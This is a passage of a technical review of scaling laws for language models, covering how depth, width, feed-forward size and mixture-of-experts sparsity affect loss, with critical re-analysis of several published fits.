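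McLeish and colleagues then picked five Gemstones that resemble five Chinchilla models in size and aspect ratio, and kept only checkpoints with similar numbers of tokens. Restricting both sets of runs this way lowered the additive law's slope from 0.697 to 0.632 for the Gemstones and raised it from 0.513 to 0.612 for the Chinchilla models. Most of the disagreement between the two studies therefore disappears when they use comparable models, even though their training text and methods differ. The choice of models can move this slope by about 0.1, so it can surely also move the exponents of a law with more terms.

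The error of 0.63% on held-out models above 1.8 billion parameters is for the additive law in parameters and tokens, so it does not test separate terms for depth and width. When the fit included the large models, the error on them was slightly higher, at 0.68%, which suggests that the remaining error has little to do with extrapolation. Some of it probably comes from shape, since the law predicts nearly the same loss for the three largest models, whose aspect ratios are 31, 76 and 256. For a model with 2 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, a 0.63% change in loss is equivalent to the effect of about 16% more parameters under the refit.

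The widest models in the collection had sudden jumps in loss after about 50 billion tokens. McLeish and colleagues restarted some of them with more conservative learning rates and initial weights, suited to models with more layers. All 22 models reached 350 billion tokens, but most of the restarted ones diverged soon afterwards. The deep models may also have trained poorly, if Dey and colleagues are right about the learning-rate rule.

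### A claimed critical depth

*The Depth Delusion* proposes a different kind of law, in which extra layers do active harm. It keeps the additive law and adds a penalty that is zero up to a critical depth ℓ_c and then grows in proportion to the excess:

(γ/m^μ) × max(0, ℓ/ℓ_c − 1)

The proposed cause is that the training signal weakens as it travels back from the output, so the earliest layers of a deep model barely learn. Measurements of the signal after 1,000 steps suggested that the number of layers it reaches grows as m^0.44. The paper concludes from this that GPT-3, with 96 layers, is about four times too deep.

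The evidence is 30 models from 27 million to about 7 billion parameters. At width 512, a model with 16 layers had a loss of 3.435, one with 24 layers 3.468 and one with 32 layers 3.441. The first step up is the central example of harm from depth, but 0.033 nats is not much more than the 0.02 that Kaplan and colleagues attributed to the random seed, and the penalty term cannot explain why the loss fell again at 32 layers. The larger models make a better case:

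| Layers × width | Aspect ratio | Total parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 2,560 | 213 | 1.21 billion | 2.847 |
| 24 × 1,792 | 75 | 1.11 billion | 2.821 |
| 48 × 1,280 | 27 | 1.08 billion | 2.839 |
| 80 × 1,024 | 13 | 1.11 billion | 2.978 |
| 16 × 3,840 | 240 | 3.23 billion | 2.553 |
| 40 × 2,432 | 61 | 3.09 billion | 2.519 |
| 72 × 1,792 | 25 | 2.96 billion | 2.681 |
| 32 × 4,096 | 128 | 6.86 billion | 2.298 |
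| 64 × 2,816 | 44 | 6.38 billion | 2.417 |

All 30 models used the same peel learning rate, 0.0003, and the same random seed. The paper presents the shared seed as a way to isolate the effect of architecture, but a single seed can't show how much the loss would vary by chance. The published standard errors, around 0.01, come from fluctuations near the end of each run. The shared learning rate is a bigger worry because it can make deep models look worse than they need to be. With the CompleteP rules, models with 1.5 billion parameters stayed within 1% of the best loss down to an aspect ratio of about 12. Here the 72-layer model, with a ratio of 25, has a loss 6% above the best.

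The fitted law is also very imprecise. The 95% interval for its size exponent runs from −0.21 to 0.65, so the data are compatible with size having no effect, or even with larger models doing worse. This is partly because the larger models also trained on more text, up to 140 billion tokens compared with 6.4 billion for the small ones, which makes the effects of size and data hard to separate. The law's typical error is 0.113 nats, about as large as the headline result, a 0.119-nat gap between the two biggest models.

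The paper gives two sizes for the 64-layer model in that comparison, 6.38 billion and 7.08 billion parameters. The layer dimensions support the smaller number, which makes this model 7% smaller than the shallower one, although the paper calls it larger. Under the refit, the size difference explains only about 0.005 nats of the gap. A 56-layer model, omitted from the table above, is listed with a width of 2,176, but its parameter count fits a width of 2,048.

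*The Depth Delusion* states that the best depth grows as C^0.12 and the best width as C^0.34, but these exponents do not follow from the law. The derivation assumes that the model is below the critical depth, which sets the penalty to zero. The loss then depends on shape only through N, so every combination of depth and width with the same ℓm² is equally good and there is no best shape. With the paper's constants, the general formulas at the end of the derivation give an exponent of 0.28 for both depth and width.

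The paper's conclusion about GPT-3 depends on approximating the critical depth as ℓ_c = 2.43 ln m instead of using the power law m^0.44. The logarithm fits the signal measurements much less well (an R² of 0.60 against 0.98). If both formulas are set to 15 layers at width 512, the logarithm gives 23 layers at GPT-3's width of 12,288, while the power law gives about 62. The logarithmic rule also conflicts with the models in the table. It gives a critical depth of 18 to 20 layers for the best shapes, which have 24, 40 and 32 layers.

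Setting aside the critical depth, the table mostly agrees with other work. The best aspect ratios are 75 at 1 billion parameters and 61 at 3 billion, close to the 62 that Dey and colleagues found at 1.5 billion and the 64 that Liu and Gore calculated. The table has only two shapes at 7 billion, so the best one could lie between them or to either side.

### Predicted and measured costs of unusual shapes

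These comparisons roughly test the inverse law (a = b = 1), because they include shapes far from the Chinchilla line. A best aspect ratio of 64 and a size term of 0.357 nats at 10⁹ parameters imply c_m ≈ 416 and c_ℓ ≈ 3.25. The next table uses these coefficients to predict how much higher the first model's loss should be than the second's in each pair.

| Models compared, layers × width | Study | Predicted extra loss | Measured extra loss |
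|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 4,288 and 48 × 1,600 | Kaplan and colleagues | 0.31 | under 0.07 |
| 12 × 2,560 and 24 × 1,792 | *The Depth Delusion* | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 16 × 3,840 and 40 × 2,432 | *The Depth Delusion* | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 179 × 832 and 32 × 1,984 | Dey and colleagues, CompleteP | 0.21 | about 0.05 |
| 80 × 1,024 and 24 × 1,792 | *The Depth Delusion* | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 72 × 1,792 and 40 × 2,432 | *The Depth Delusion* | 0.02 | 0.16 |
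| 64 × 2,816 and 32 × 4,096 | *The Depth Delusion* | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The law overestimates how much shallowness increases loss in all three cases, by a factor of two to more than four. For deep models, it predicts too high a loss for the carefully tuned example and too low a loss for the untuned ones, so training settings seem to affect the loss of deep models more than anything included in the law. The studies used different text and tokenizers, which could shift the coefficients, but a single change of scale could not correct errors in both directions.

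The inverse law therefore predicts the best shape approximately, but it poorly predicts the losses of deeper and shallower models. This is to be expected, because its coefficients were fitted to models that nearly all lie close to the optimum. The shallow cases suggest that the true depth term is smaller than 3.25/ℓ at 6 to 16 layers, or that it rises less steeply as layers are removed. Testing these two explanations would require a fit to well-tuned models with widely varied aspect ratios. The Gemstones, with ratios from 3 to 320, come closest to covering the necessary range, but their training problems are worst at the extremes, where the two explanations differ most.

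## Sweeps of feed-forward size

All the Gemstones models have an expansion ratio of 4, so a law fitted to them cannot show how loss depends on feed-forward size. Other studies vary that size at a fixed parameter count. They mostly find the best size rather than fit an exponent, partly because another part of the model has to shrink when the feed-forward block grows.

A standard layer of width m, with a feed-forward part r times as wide, has about (4 + 2r)m² parameters, so doubling r from 4 to 8 raises the count from 12m² to 20m². To keep a model with 24 layers of width 1,024 at 302 million parameters, one could cut the depth to about 14 layers or the width to about 793. One could also narrow the attention part to an inner width h, which gives its matrices 4mh parameters. The layer then stays at 12m² if h = (3 − r/2)m, which leaves attention half its usual width at r = 5 and nothing at r =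 6. The best r therefore depends on whether depth, width or attention is reduced to offset the larger feed-forward part.

When a sweep shrinks attention to make room for a larger feed-forward layer, the useful quantity is q, the ratio of feed-forward to attention parameters. Let r be the feed-forward width divided by the model width. With square attention matrices, q is 2 for an ordinary block with r = 4 and for a gated block with r = 8/3. It is 3 for a gated block with r = 4.

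### The 2020 sweep

The usual ratio of 4 between feed-forward size and width comes from the original transformer, and Kaplan and colleagues treated it as standard in their formula for parameter count. They also varied the feed-forward size, adjusting the width to keep the number of non-embedding parameters fixed, and the loss changed by only a few per cent over a wide range of ratios.

This sweep changed both r and the model's width. At fixed depth, lowering r from 4 to 1 makes the model 41% wider, so a flat curve could mean that r hardly matters or that the extra width made up for the smaller feed-forward block. A difference of a few per cent also matters, because matching it through size alone would take many more parameters. The sweep showed that r = 4 was a reasonable choice, but not that it was the best one.

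### A law conditional on size

Bian, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed sweep for dense models, reported in *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture*. They trained over 200 models with 80 million to 3 billion non-embedding parameters. They fixed the depth at each size, with 12 layers at 80, 145 and 297 million parameters, 16 at 1 billion and 28 at 3 billion. To change q, they added or removed attention heads, the parallel units of the attention part, and adjusted the feed-forward block to match. Most models trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, but those with 3 billion parameters trained on only about 35.

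At each of the three small sizes, the loss traced a U-shaped curve against width when q was fixed, and another against q when width was fixed. Dividing the width by √N lined up the minima for different sizes. Bian and colleagues fitted both kinds of curve with

c₀ + c₁ ln x + c₂/x

The last term dominates when x is small and the logarithm when x is large. The minimum is at x = c₂/c₁.

Their law has two steps. The first finds L_opt, the lowest loss that any shape reaches for a given N and D. This can come from the additive law, but for models below 1 billion parameters they took it directly from the sweep. The second step corrects L_opt for the actual shape:

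L = (a₀ + a₁ ln x + a₂/x) × (b₀ + b₁ ln q + b₂/q) × L_opt, with x = m/√N

The constants fitted to the three small sizes were a₀ = 2.697, a₁ = 0.0974, a₂ = 0.0078, b₀ = 0.3870, b₁ = 0.0063 and b₂ = 0.0065. The best q is therefore 0.0065/0.0063 ≈ 1.03, and the best width is about 0.08√N. Only five of the six constants are independent, because doubling every a and halving every b leaves the prediction unchanged.

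The curve is very flat near its minimum. With these constants, the traditional q = 2 raises the loss by only 0.3%, and q = 4.8, the value in Meta's Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters, raises it by 1.2%.

Bian and colleagues considered it unrealistic to fit one formula in width, q, N and D across all configurations. They tried letting width and q interact through a single correction that depends on the product qm/√N, but it predicted the loss of larger models clearly worse than separate corrections did. This is weak evidence against joint formulas in general, because the version they tried has half as many constants and predicts the same loss for any two shapes with the same product, such as a narrow model with little attention and a wide one with a lot. Adding the separate corrections for width and q to L_opt worked about as well as multiplying L_opt by them.

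Bian and colleagues fitted the law only to models with q between 0.5 and 5, because using the wider range of 0.1 to 12.6 made its ranking of larger models worse.

### Errors on larger models

Bian and colleagues tested the law by fitting it to the smaller sizes and predicting the loss at the next size up. They report low squared errors and high rank correlations at 145 million, 297 million and 1 billion parameters. At the first two sizes they took L_opt from measurements, so those tests check how well the law ranks shapes and predicts the differences in loss between them, but not whether it predicts the overall level of loss.

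They then trained the recommended shapes, called Panda, alongside the Llama 3.2 shapes on the same text:

| Shape | Layers × width | r | q | Loss | Mean accuracy on nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 16 × 2,048 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 2.803 | 54.9% |
| Panda, 1 billion | 16 × 2,560 | 1.6 | 1.07 | 2.782 | 57.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 28 × 3,072 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.625 | 61.9% |
| Panda, 3 billion | 28 × 4,096 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.619 | 62.5% |
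| Panda, 3 billion, refitted | 28 × 4,096 | 1.1 | 1.23 | 2.606 | 62.5% |

The Panda shape had the lowest loss of all the variants tried at 1 billion parameters, so the law's prediction was in the right region. But the law overestimated the gain. Its published constants predict a gap of 0.036 nats between the Llama and Panda shapes, and the measured gap was 0.021 nats. The measured gap is equivalent to about 19% more parameters under the 2024 refit.

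The last row comes from a law refitted only to the models with 1 billion parameters. Bian and colleagues infer from its lower loss that the constants change with size and that fitting models close to the target is better. But the refitted constants predict a difference of less than 0.001 nats between the two larger Panda shapes, far below the measured 0.013. Chance variation between runs could account for most of that gap.

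A more basic difficulty is that a stable best q does not imply a stable best expansion ratio. For a gated block, the parameter count gives

r = (N/m²) × q / (3ℓ(1 + q))

With m = 0.08√N and q = 1.03, the recommended expansion ratio is about 26/ℓ, or 2.2 at 12 layers, 1.7 at 16 and 0.9 at 28. The calculation assumes that the best value of m/√N is the same at every depth. The original fit used only 12-layer models, so it could not test that assumption.

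The choice of q also affects how fast a model generates text. Attention stores keys and values for every earlier token, which slows generation. In one test, a 1-billion-parameter model with the Panda shape generated text a third more slowly than one with the Llama shape. A high q can therefore be sensible for a deployed model even if it raises the loss.

### Replacing one wide block with several narrow ones

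Liao and colleagues question whether the feed-forward block needs to expand the vector. Each layer of their hourglass transformers applies several blocks that compress it, one after another. In a controlled test, they trained models with 113 million parameters, 12 layers and a width of 768. The conventional model had one block per layer, with an inner length of 3,072, and reached a loss of 3.766. Dividing the same total inner length among 5, 6, 8 or 10 hourglass blocks gave losses of 3.749, 3.752, 3.742 and 3.747.

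All four losses are lower, by 0.014 to 0.024 nats, but that is about the difference that Kaplan and colleagues attributed to the random seed. The result does not contradict the 2020 sweep. Earlier experiments found that single hourglass blocks did worse than conventional ones, whereas here each layer has more non-linear steps in sequence.

A smaller expansion ratio can also help an ordinary block. At 403 million parameters, a model with width 1,408 and r = 1.5 did better than one with width 1,024 and r = 4. Both models had a fixed, untrained output matrix, so the wider one could not gain from extra compute spent training that matrix. In ordinary training, changing the ratio at this size did not consistently improve on the standard shape.

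The larger hourglass models are wider than conventional models of equal size and have far fewer layers, and their attention is narrower than the vector passed between layers. Their losses differed from those of the conventional models by +0.002 nats at 906 million parameters, +0.008 at 3 billion and −0.005 at 8 billion. The main benefit was speed. The smallest of the three, with 12 layers instead of 24, generated text almost twice as fast at a context of 64,000 tokens. These comparisons suggest that a low loss does not require expansion, but they cannot isolate the effect of r because the models differ in several ways.

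### Different feed-forward widths in different layers

A fixed total feed-forward size can also be spread unevenly over the layers without changing the overall width m. Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, removed the feed-forward block from some layers and enlarged it in the rest. They compared models with 285 million, 570 million and 1.2 billion parameters. Concentrating the blocks in 10 to 30% of the layers raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 1.6 to 19%. Keeping them in the middle 70% of layers gave the most consistent improvement across tasks.

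Bayat, Behrouz and Courville (2026), in *Tapered Language Models*, kept a feed-forward block in every layer and found that the early layers should have the widest blocks. Their preferred schedule, a cosine taper, falls smoothly from 1.5 times the usual inner width to 0.5 times. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Layerwise FFN Width Allocation in Transformers*, tested the same taper and also set widths from measurements of a trained model. They estimated how much each block rearranges the vectors for different tokens and gave more width to the blocks that rearrange them more.

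The table converts the published perplexities into differences in loss from a model with uniform widths. Negative numbers are better.

| Study | Parameters | Feed-forward allocation | Difference in loss, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ikeda and colleagues | 1.2 billion | Middle 70% of layers only | −0.011 |
| Ikeda and colleagues | 1.2 billion | Last 70% of layers only | +0.017 |
| Bayat and colleagues | 440 million | Early third wider | −0.02 |
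| Bayat and colleagues | 440 million | Middle third wider | +0.02 |
| Bayat and colleagues | 440 million | Late third wider | +0.06 |
| Bayat and colleagues | 440 million | Cosine taper | −0.12 |
| Bayat and colleagues | 760 million | Cosine taper | −0.020 |
| Bayat and colleagues | 1.3 billion | Cosine taper | −0.013 |
| Mudarisov and colleagues | 440 million | Cosine taper | −0.003 |
| Mudarisov and colleagues | 440 million | Best measured allocation | −0.019 |

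The results for Ikeda's models and the two larger tapered models are on Wikipedia text, and the rest are on held-out text from the training source.

There are good reasons to doubt the cosine taper's gain of 0.12 nats. Bayat and colleagues also tried a linear taper and an S-shaped one between the same endpoints, and these gained only 0.02 and 0.01 nats. The cosine curve lies between those two almost everywhere and never differs from the linear one by more than about 11% of the usual inner length. It is hard to see why such a small change in widths would lower the loss by another 0.10 nats. Mudarisov and colleagues found a gain one fortieth as large at the same model size, averaged over five random seeds. They used different text and training settings, which could explain part of the difference.

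Their own best allocation gained 0.019 nats on average. Losses for each allocation varied by about 0.02 nats between seeds, but every allocation used the same five seeds, so the differences between allocations may vary less. Without the spread of those differences across seeds, it is unclear how reliable the gain is.

The studies also disagree about the middle layers. Ikeda and colleagues' best models concentrate feed-forward capacity there, while Bayat and colleagues found that widening the middle third raised the loss. The interventions differ, since Ikeda and colleagues removed feed-forward blocks, which is more drastic than narrowing them. Depth may matter too. In their 570-million-parameter models, the best arrangement at 40 layers removed the last 10% of the blocks, but none of the top five arrangements at 24 layers favoured the early blocks.

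### Dividing compute between experts and attention

In mixture-of-experts models, the same trade-off is between attention and the experts. Laws for total and active parameters usually treat this split as fixed. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts*, instead fit a law for the best split. They measure it as the ratio of expert compute to attention compute, written ρ here. Unlike q, ρ includes the compute used to compare queries with keys.

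Each token used three experts per layer, one of them shared by all tokens, out of a total of 17, 33, 65 or 129. Sparsity S is the share of experts left unused, which ranged from 82% to 98%. For several model sizes at each sparsity, Li and colleagues varied ρ from 0.2 to 1.5 while holding compute per token fixed. The best ratio followed

ρ* = α C^β, with α = 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ (1 − S)^(−1.23) and β = 0.24 (1 − S)^0.21

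C is the total training compute in operations. Both the coefficient and the exponent depend on sparsity, so as compute grows, the split should change at different rates in models with different shares of unused experts.

For example, suppose a model uses 3 of 33 experts and has a training budget of 10²⁰ operations. Then 1 − S is 1/11, which gives α ≈ 0.00128 and β ≈ 0.145. The best ratio is 0.00128 × (10²⁰)^0.145 ≈ 1.02, so experts should get about 50.5% of the compute that the two parts share. With ten times the budget, the ratio rises to 1.42 and their share to 59%. The same calculation for all four designs gives:

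| Total experts | Unused share | β | Best ρ at 10²⁰ operations | Best ρ at 10²¹ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 82.4% | 0.167 | 1.22 | 1.79 |
| 33 | 90.9% | 0.145 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| 65 | 95.4% | 0.126 | 0.97 | 1.29 |
| 129 | 97.7% | 0.109 | 1.03 | 1.33 |

The ratio of 1.79 is above the highest in the sweep, and applying the formula to a large current model requires extrapolating much further. At 10²⁵ operations, the formula gives the 33-expert design a ratio of 5.4, with 84% of the compute going to experts.

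The upward trend is also less certain than it appears from the formula. When the best measured ratio fell as compute rose, Li and colleagues treated the fall as noise and chose another ratio, provided its loss was within 0.001 nats of the lowest. Near a flat minimum, even that small tolerance can change the chosen ratio substantially. The procedure assumes that ρ* rises with compute, so the fitted β is not independent evidence that it does.

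They also propose a formula for the loss itself, with a term that grows with ρ/(1 + ρ). At a fixed parameter count this term always increases with ρ, so it cannot produce the minimum that the first formula describes. The published constants include an irreducible loss of 13.7 nats, whereas uniform guessing over the 128,000-token vocabulary would give only 11.8. At least one constant must be wrong or misprinted, so the formula is unusable as published.

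### Whether the expansion ratio has an exponent

None of these studies fits an exponent for the expansion ratio. Mudarisov and colleagues assume that a block's error falls as a power of its inner length, but they set the exponent from an estimate of how many dimensions the token vectors occupy, not by fitting losses at different lengths. The exponent β in the mixture-of-experts law describes how the best split changes with compute. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues fitted a law with an exponent for inner length, but it predicts the classification error of image models.

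The position of a minimum says little about the exponents behind it. Suppose that the feed-forward part has size f and attention has size h, and that they contribute c_f/f^p and c_h/h^s to the loss. With f + h fixed, the minimum satisfies

p c_f/f^(p+1) = s c_h/h^(s+1)

This is one equation with four unknown constants. Tracking how the minimum shifts as models grow gives more information, because the best f/h stays constant only if p = s. In the dense models of Bian and colleagues, the best q rose from 1.03 when fitted to small models to 1.23 when fitted at 1 billion parameters, which would make p slightly smaller than s. But the predicted loss differs by less than 0.1% between those two values of q, so small errors in the measured losses could produce the whole shift. Estimating p directly would require increasing the feed-forward size while keeping depth, width and attention fixed and letting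 the parameter count grow.

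## Sweeps of sparsity in mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, extra experts add parameters but almost no compute per token, so a loss law needs at least one variable beyond model size and data. Researchers have used the number of experts, the share that stays idle and the size of each expert. Most of their laws predict the lowest loss for very sparse models when compute is the only limit. Researchers disagree about whether the best sparsity changes with scale, mainly because they hold different quantities fixed.

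### Routing, shared experts and granularity

The router in each MoE layer is a matrix with one row per expert, and it gives every expert a score for the current token. The layer runs the K experts with the highest scores and combines their outputs, giving more weight to higher scores. Shared experts process every token regardless of score. A router can end up sending most tokens to a few experts, so training usually includes a penalty or a score correction to even out the load.

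Granularity describes how finely a model divides its experts. The 24-layer example model has eight experts per layer, each with an inner length of 4,096, and each token uses one of them. Cutting every expert into four raises the granularity from 1 to 4 and gives 32 experts with an inner length of 1,024. If each token now uses four experts, the total and active parameter counts stay the same, but the router can choose among 35,960 combinations instead of 8.

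### Four sparsities for one model

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, describe a model with 12 layers of width 1,024. Each layer has 32 routed experts, of which each token uses four, and one shared expert. The model has 907 million parameters outside its embeddings, of which 181 million are active. Its sparsity depends on what one counts:

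| Definition | Calculation | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Unused share of routed experts | 28/32 | 87.5% |
| Unused share of all experts | 28/33 | 84.8% |
| Unused share of parameters outside embeddings | 726/907 | 80.0% |
| Unused share of all parameters | 726/1,010 | 71.9% |

The last row assumes a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and separate input and output matrices.

The gap between these definitions changes with the number of experts, because attention and the shared expert are always active. If the same model had 8 routed experts instead of 32, 50% of its routed experts and 63% of its parameters would be active. With 256, the shares would be 1.6% and 2.7%. Going from 8 to 256 reduces the active share 32-fold when counted by routed experts and about 24-fold when counted by parameters, so an exponent fitted to one definition of sparsity does not carry over to another.

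### The first interaction term

Clark and colleagues proposed an early MoE law in 2022, in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*. They varied model size and the number of experts but trained every model on the same amount of text. As Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) restate it in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, the formula is

L = a x^δ N^(α + γ ln x)

Here N is the number of active parameters and α is negative. The variable x is an adjusted number of experts, which allows for overheads when there are few experts and for diminishing returns when there are many. In logarithms, the law becomes

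ln L = ln a + α ln N + δ ln x + γ (ln x)(ln N)

The last term is an interaction. It makes the slope of log loss against log size α + γ ln x, so the size exponent varies with sparsity. Without it, multiplying the model size by ten would lower the loss by the same percentage whatever the number of experts. The interaction also makes the benefit of extra experts depend on model size. If δ is negative and γ positive, that benefit shrinks as the model grows and disappears at N = exp(−δ/γ). Clark and colleagues concluded that MoE models are more efficient than dense ones only up to a certain size.

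In 2024, Krajewski and colleagues challenged this conclusion in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*. They attributed the limit partly to the fixed amount of text and the fixed expert size. They made granularity a variable in their scaling law and let the training length vary. With both adjusted, MoE models beat dense models at every compute budget.

### Separate exponents for each number of experts

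Ludziejewski and colleagues put Clark's interaction into both terms of the additive law:

L = E + a x^δ N^(α + γ ln x) + b x^ω D^(β + ζ ln x)

For any fixed number of experts, this is the ordinary additive law, with coefficients and exponents that depend on that number. The irreducible loss E is the same for every number of experts, on the assumption that the entropy of text does not depend on the model. The new terms in D let the benefit of experts vary with training length, which Clark's law does not allow.

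The fit used more than 280 runs with 1 to 32 experts per layer, of which each token used one. The models had up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters. Written in the usual form, A/N^α + B/D^β, the fitted constants are:

| Experts | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 30.4 | 0.182 | 54.0 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 24.8 | 0.173 | 87.7 | 0.219 |
| 8 | 21.8 | 0.168 | 119.9 | 0.234 |
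| 32 | 16.5 | 0.156 | 234.7 | 0.265 |

From the dense model to the 32-expert model, the size exponent falls by 14% and the data exponent rises by 35%. These constants help explain the earlier disagreement. Extra experts stop reducing the size term at about 13 billion active parameters, much as Clark and colleagues found. But they also reduce the data term once training exceeds about 2 billion tokens, and that benefit does not fade in the same way.

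For a model with 1 billion active parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, going from dense to 32 experts lowers the predicted loss by 0.122 nats, of which 0.047 comes from the size term. At 10 billion active parameters and 200 billion tokens, beyond the range of the fit, the predicted reduction is 0.093 nats, of which only 0.004 comes from the size term. A study that kept the amount of text fixed would have missed most of both reductions.

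Whether sparse models gain more than dense ones from growing depends on whether they are matched by active or total parameters. Under this law, doubling the size of a dense model with 1 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.083 nats, while doubling a 32-expert model with the same number of active parameters lowers it by 0.067. If both models start with 10 billion total parameters, doubling lowers the loss by 0.055 nats for the dense model and 0.076 for the sparse one, because the sparse model has only about 450 million active parameters and more room to improve.

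The exponents also determine how to divide compute between model size and training data. The optimal number of active parameters grows with compute C as C^0.52 for dense models and C^0.63 for models with 32 experts. At 10²⁰ operations, the best dense model has 1.7 billion parameters and trains on 9.7 billion tokens, while the best 32-expert model has 669 million active parameters and trains on 24.9 billion tokens. At 10²² operations, the optimal sizes are proportionally closer, at 18.8 billion active parameters for the dense model and 12.2 billion for the 32-expert model.

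Ludziejewski and colleagues left the 30 runs with the lowest losses out of the fit, and the law had a root-mean-square error of 0.0039 nats on them. That figure is slightly optimistic because the held-out runs still influenced the choice of final constants, which they selected from many solver runs using the sum of the errors on the fitted and held-out runs.

If compute is the only constraint, this law predicts that the largest number of experts tested is best at every budget. On a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, the best number falls from at least 32 for a training budget of 10²¹ operations to 16 for 10²², 8 for 10²³ and 1, a dense model, for 10²⁴. A sparse model can still outperform a dense one at equal memory, though. Ludziejewski and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion total parameters on equal compute, and those with two and four experts reached a lower loss than the dense one.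 The sparse models used less compute per token, so they could train on more text.

### Sparsity as a variable

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, replaced the number of experts with the unused share of experts, S, and let N stand for total parameters:

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ N^γ)

The term in c lets sparsity change the loss by the same amount at every size. The term in d is the interaction, and if δ and γ are equal, it depends only on (1 − S)N, roughly the number of active parameters. The law can therefore weight stored and active parameters separately, and the fit determines those weights. The law also has no variable specific to experts, so in principle it could describe models with sparse weights too.

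The experiments covered budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ operations and seven levels of sparsity from 0 to 98%. Abnar and colleagues left the 98% models out of the fit to test its predictions. To find the best sparsity, they instead used a quadratic surface in the logarithms of N and 1 − S for each budget.

With no limit on total parameters, the sparsest models had the lowest loss at every budget. As sparsity rose, the best total parameter count grew and the best active parameter count shrank. With total parameters fixed, loss was lowest at an intermediate sparsity, which moved towards 100% for larger models. For models below about 500 million parameters, dense models were best at most budgets.

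The paper contradicts itself about how compute affects this minimum. Its closing summary says the best sparsity at a fixed total size rises with the training budget, but the main analysis and an appendix say it falls. A fall makes more sense because, when the total is fixed, a developer can use extra compute for more text or more active parameters per token, and the returns from more text diminish. The memory results of Ludziejewski and colleagues also point to denser models as compute grows.

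Loss alone may not be enough to choose the best sparsity. Abnar and colleagues found that on most tasks, models with equal loss performed equally well regardless of sparsity, but on reading comprehension the sparser models did worse.

### More variables, or fewer

Zhao and colleagues, at Tencent and the University of Macau, fitted a law with five variables to 446 runs. The models had 133 million to 3.4 billion total parameters and 30 million to 2.2 billion active ones. With K for the number of active experts, including shared ones, and s for the fraction of those that are shared, the law is

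L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/N_act^α + (eK + f/K + ms² + ns)(1/N^α + k/N_act^α + hN_act/N)

They built it up by varying one quantity at a time:

- With total size fixed, the loss first fell as the active size grew and then rose. The terms in c and k describe the fall, and the term in h describes the rise. At a fixed total, a larger active share means fewer and bigger experts, which leaves the router less choice.
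- The loss also fell and then rose with the number of active experts. The expression eK + f/K has its minimum at K = √(f/e), about 6.8, for models of any size.
- The quadratic in s has its minimum at 0.31. For most common designs, any value from 0.13 to 0.31 raises the loss by less than 0.001 nats.

The second bracket multiplies the first, so the effect of expert design shrinks as models grow. The formula uses the same exponent α for total and active parameters because separate fits gave nearly equal values.

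The fixed optimum of about seven active experts depends on the set-up. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical bound under which the best number of active experts grows with the amount of data and depends only logarithmically on the total number of experts. In that analysis, each additional active expert adds active parameters, whereas Zhao and colleagues made the experts smaller to keep the number of active parameters constant.

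According to Zhao and colleagues' law, the active share that minimises loss falls from 43% at 20 billion total parameters to 20% at a trillion. The share falls as N^(−α/(1+α)), where N is the total number of parameters, so these figures imply an α of about 0.24. Both percentages need great caution because they are extrapolations from a fit whose largest model had 3.4 billion parameters, and the largest test model had only 9 billion. The calculation also fixes the number of tokens, so a model with a larger active share uses more compute. To allow for this, they stopped raising the active share once another percentage point lowered the loss by less than a chosen threshold. That gave 5 to 9%, but a different threshold would have given a different range. Kimi K3's active share, about 3.7%, is below that range.

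Wan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, object that the number of constants in formulas like these grows faster than the number of runs used to fit them. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted five constants to over 400 runs, or about 80 runs per constant. The five-variable law has about 37 runs per constant, and the law of Ludziejewski and colleagues has about 25.

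Wan and colleagues searched for the best architecture at six compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ operations, using over 670 models. Each MoE layer had one shared expert and 288 routed experts, of which each token used eight. In the main sweep of 216 models, they varied compute per token, the ratio of compute per token to active parameters, and the ratio of total to active parameters. At every budget, the loss stayed close to its lowest value when the ratio of total to active parameters was between 18 and 25, meaning that 4.0 to 5.6% of parameters were active.

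This experiment differs from changing the number of experts. The share of experts unused per token stayed at about 97%, and the ratio of total to active parameters changed only because the models split their active parameters differently between experts and the parts that every token uses. By the published formula, experts hold 55% of the active parameters at a ratio of 18 and 77% at a ratio of 25. Li and colleagues found that the best split between experts and attention depends on sparsity, so the flat range may move in models with more or fewer experts.

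*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian et al., 2025) combines the effects of the active share and granularity in a single measure, efficiency leverage, which expresses how much compute an MoE model saves compared with a dense one. Its variables are much the same as those of Abnar and colleagues, plus the proportion of shared experts.

### A law with sparsity and expert size

*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) covers the widest range of total sizes, with about 150 MoE models of 0.22 to 79 billion parameters. The models had 0.1 to 2.7 billion active parameters and were trained on 2.9 to 56 billion tokens. The paper defines sparsity as the unused share of parameters, which ranged from 50 to 98%. Its split factor G is the inner width of an ordinary feed-forward block divided by that of one expert. G resembles granularity, but raising it does not automatically increase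 the number of experts each token uses, so a higher G can reduce the number of active parameters.

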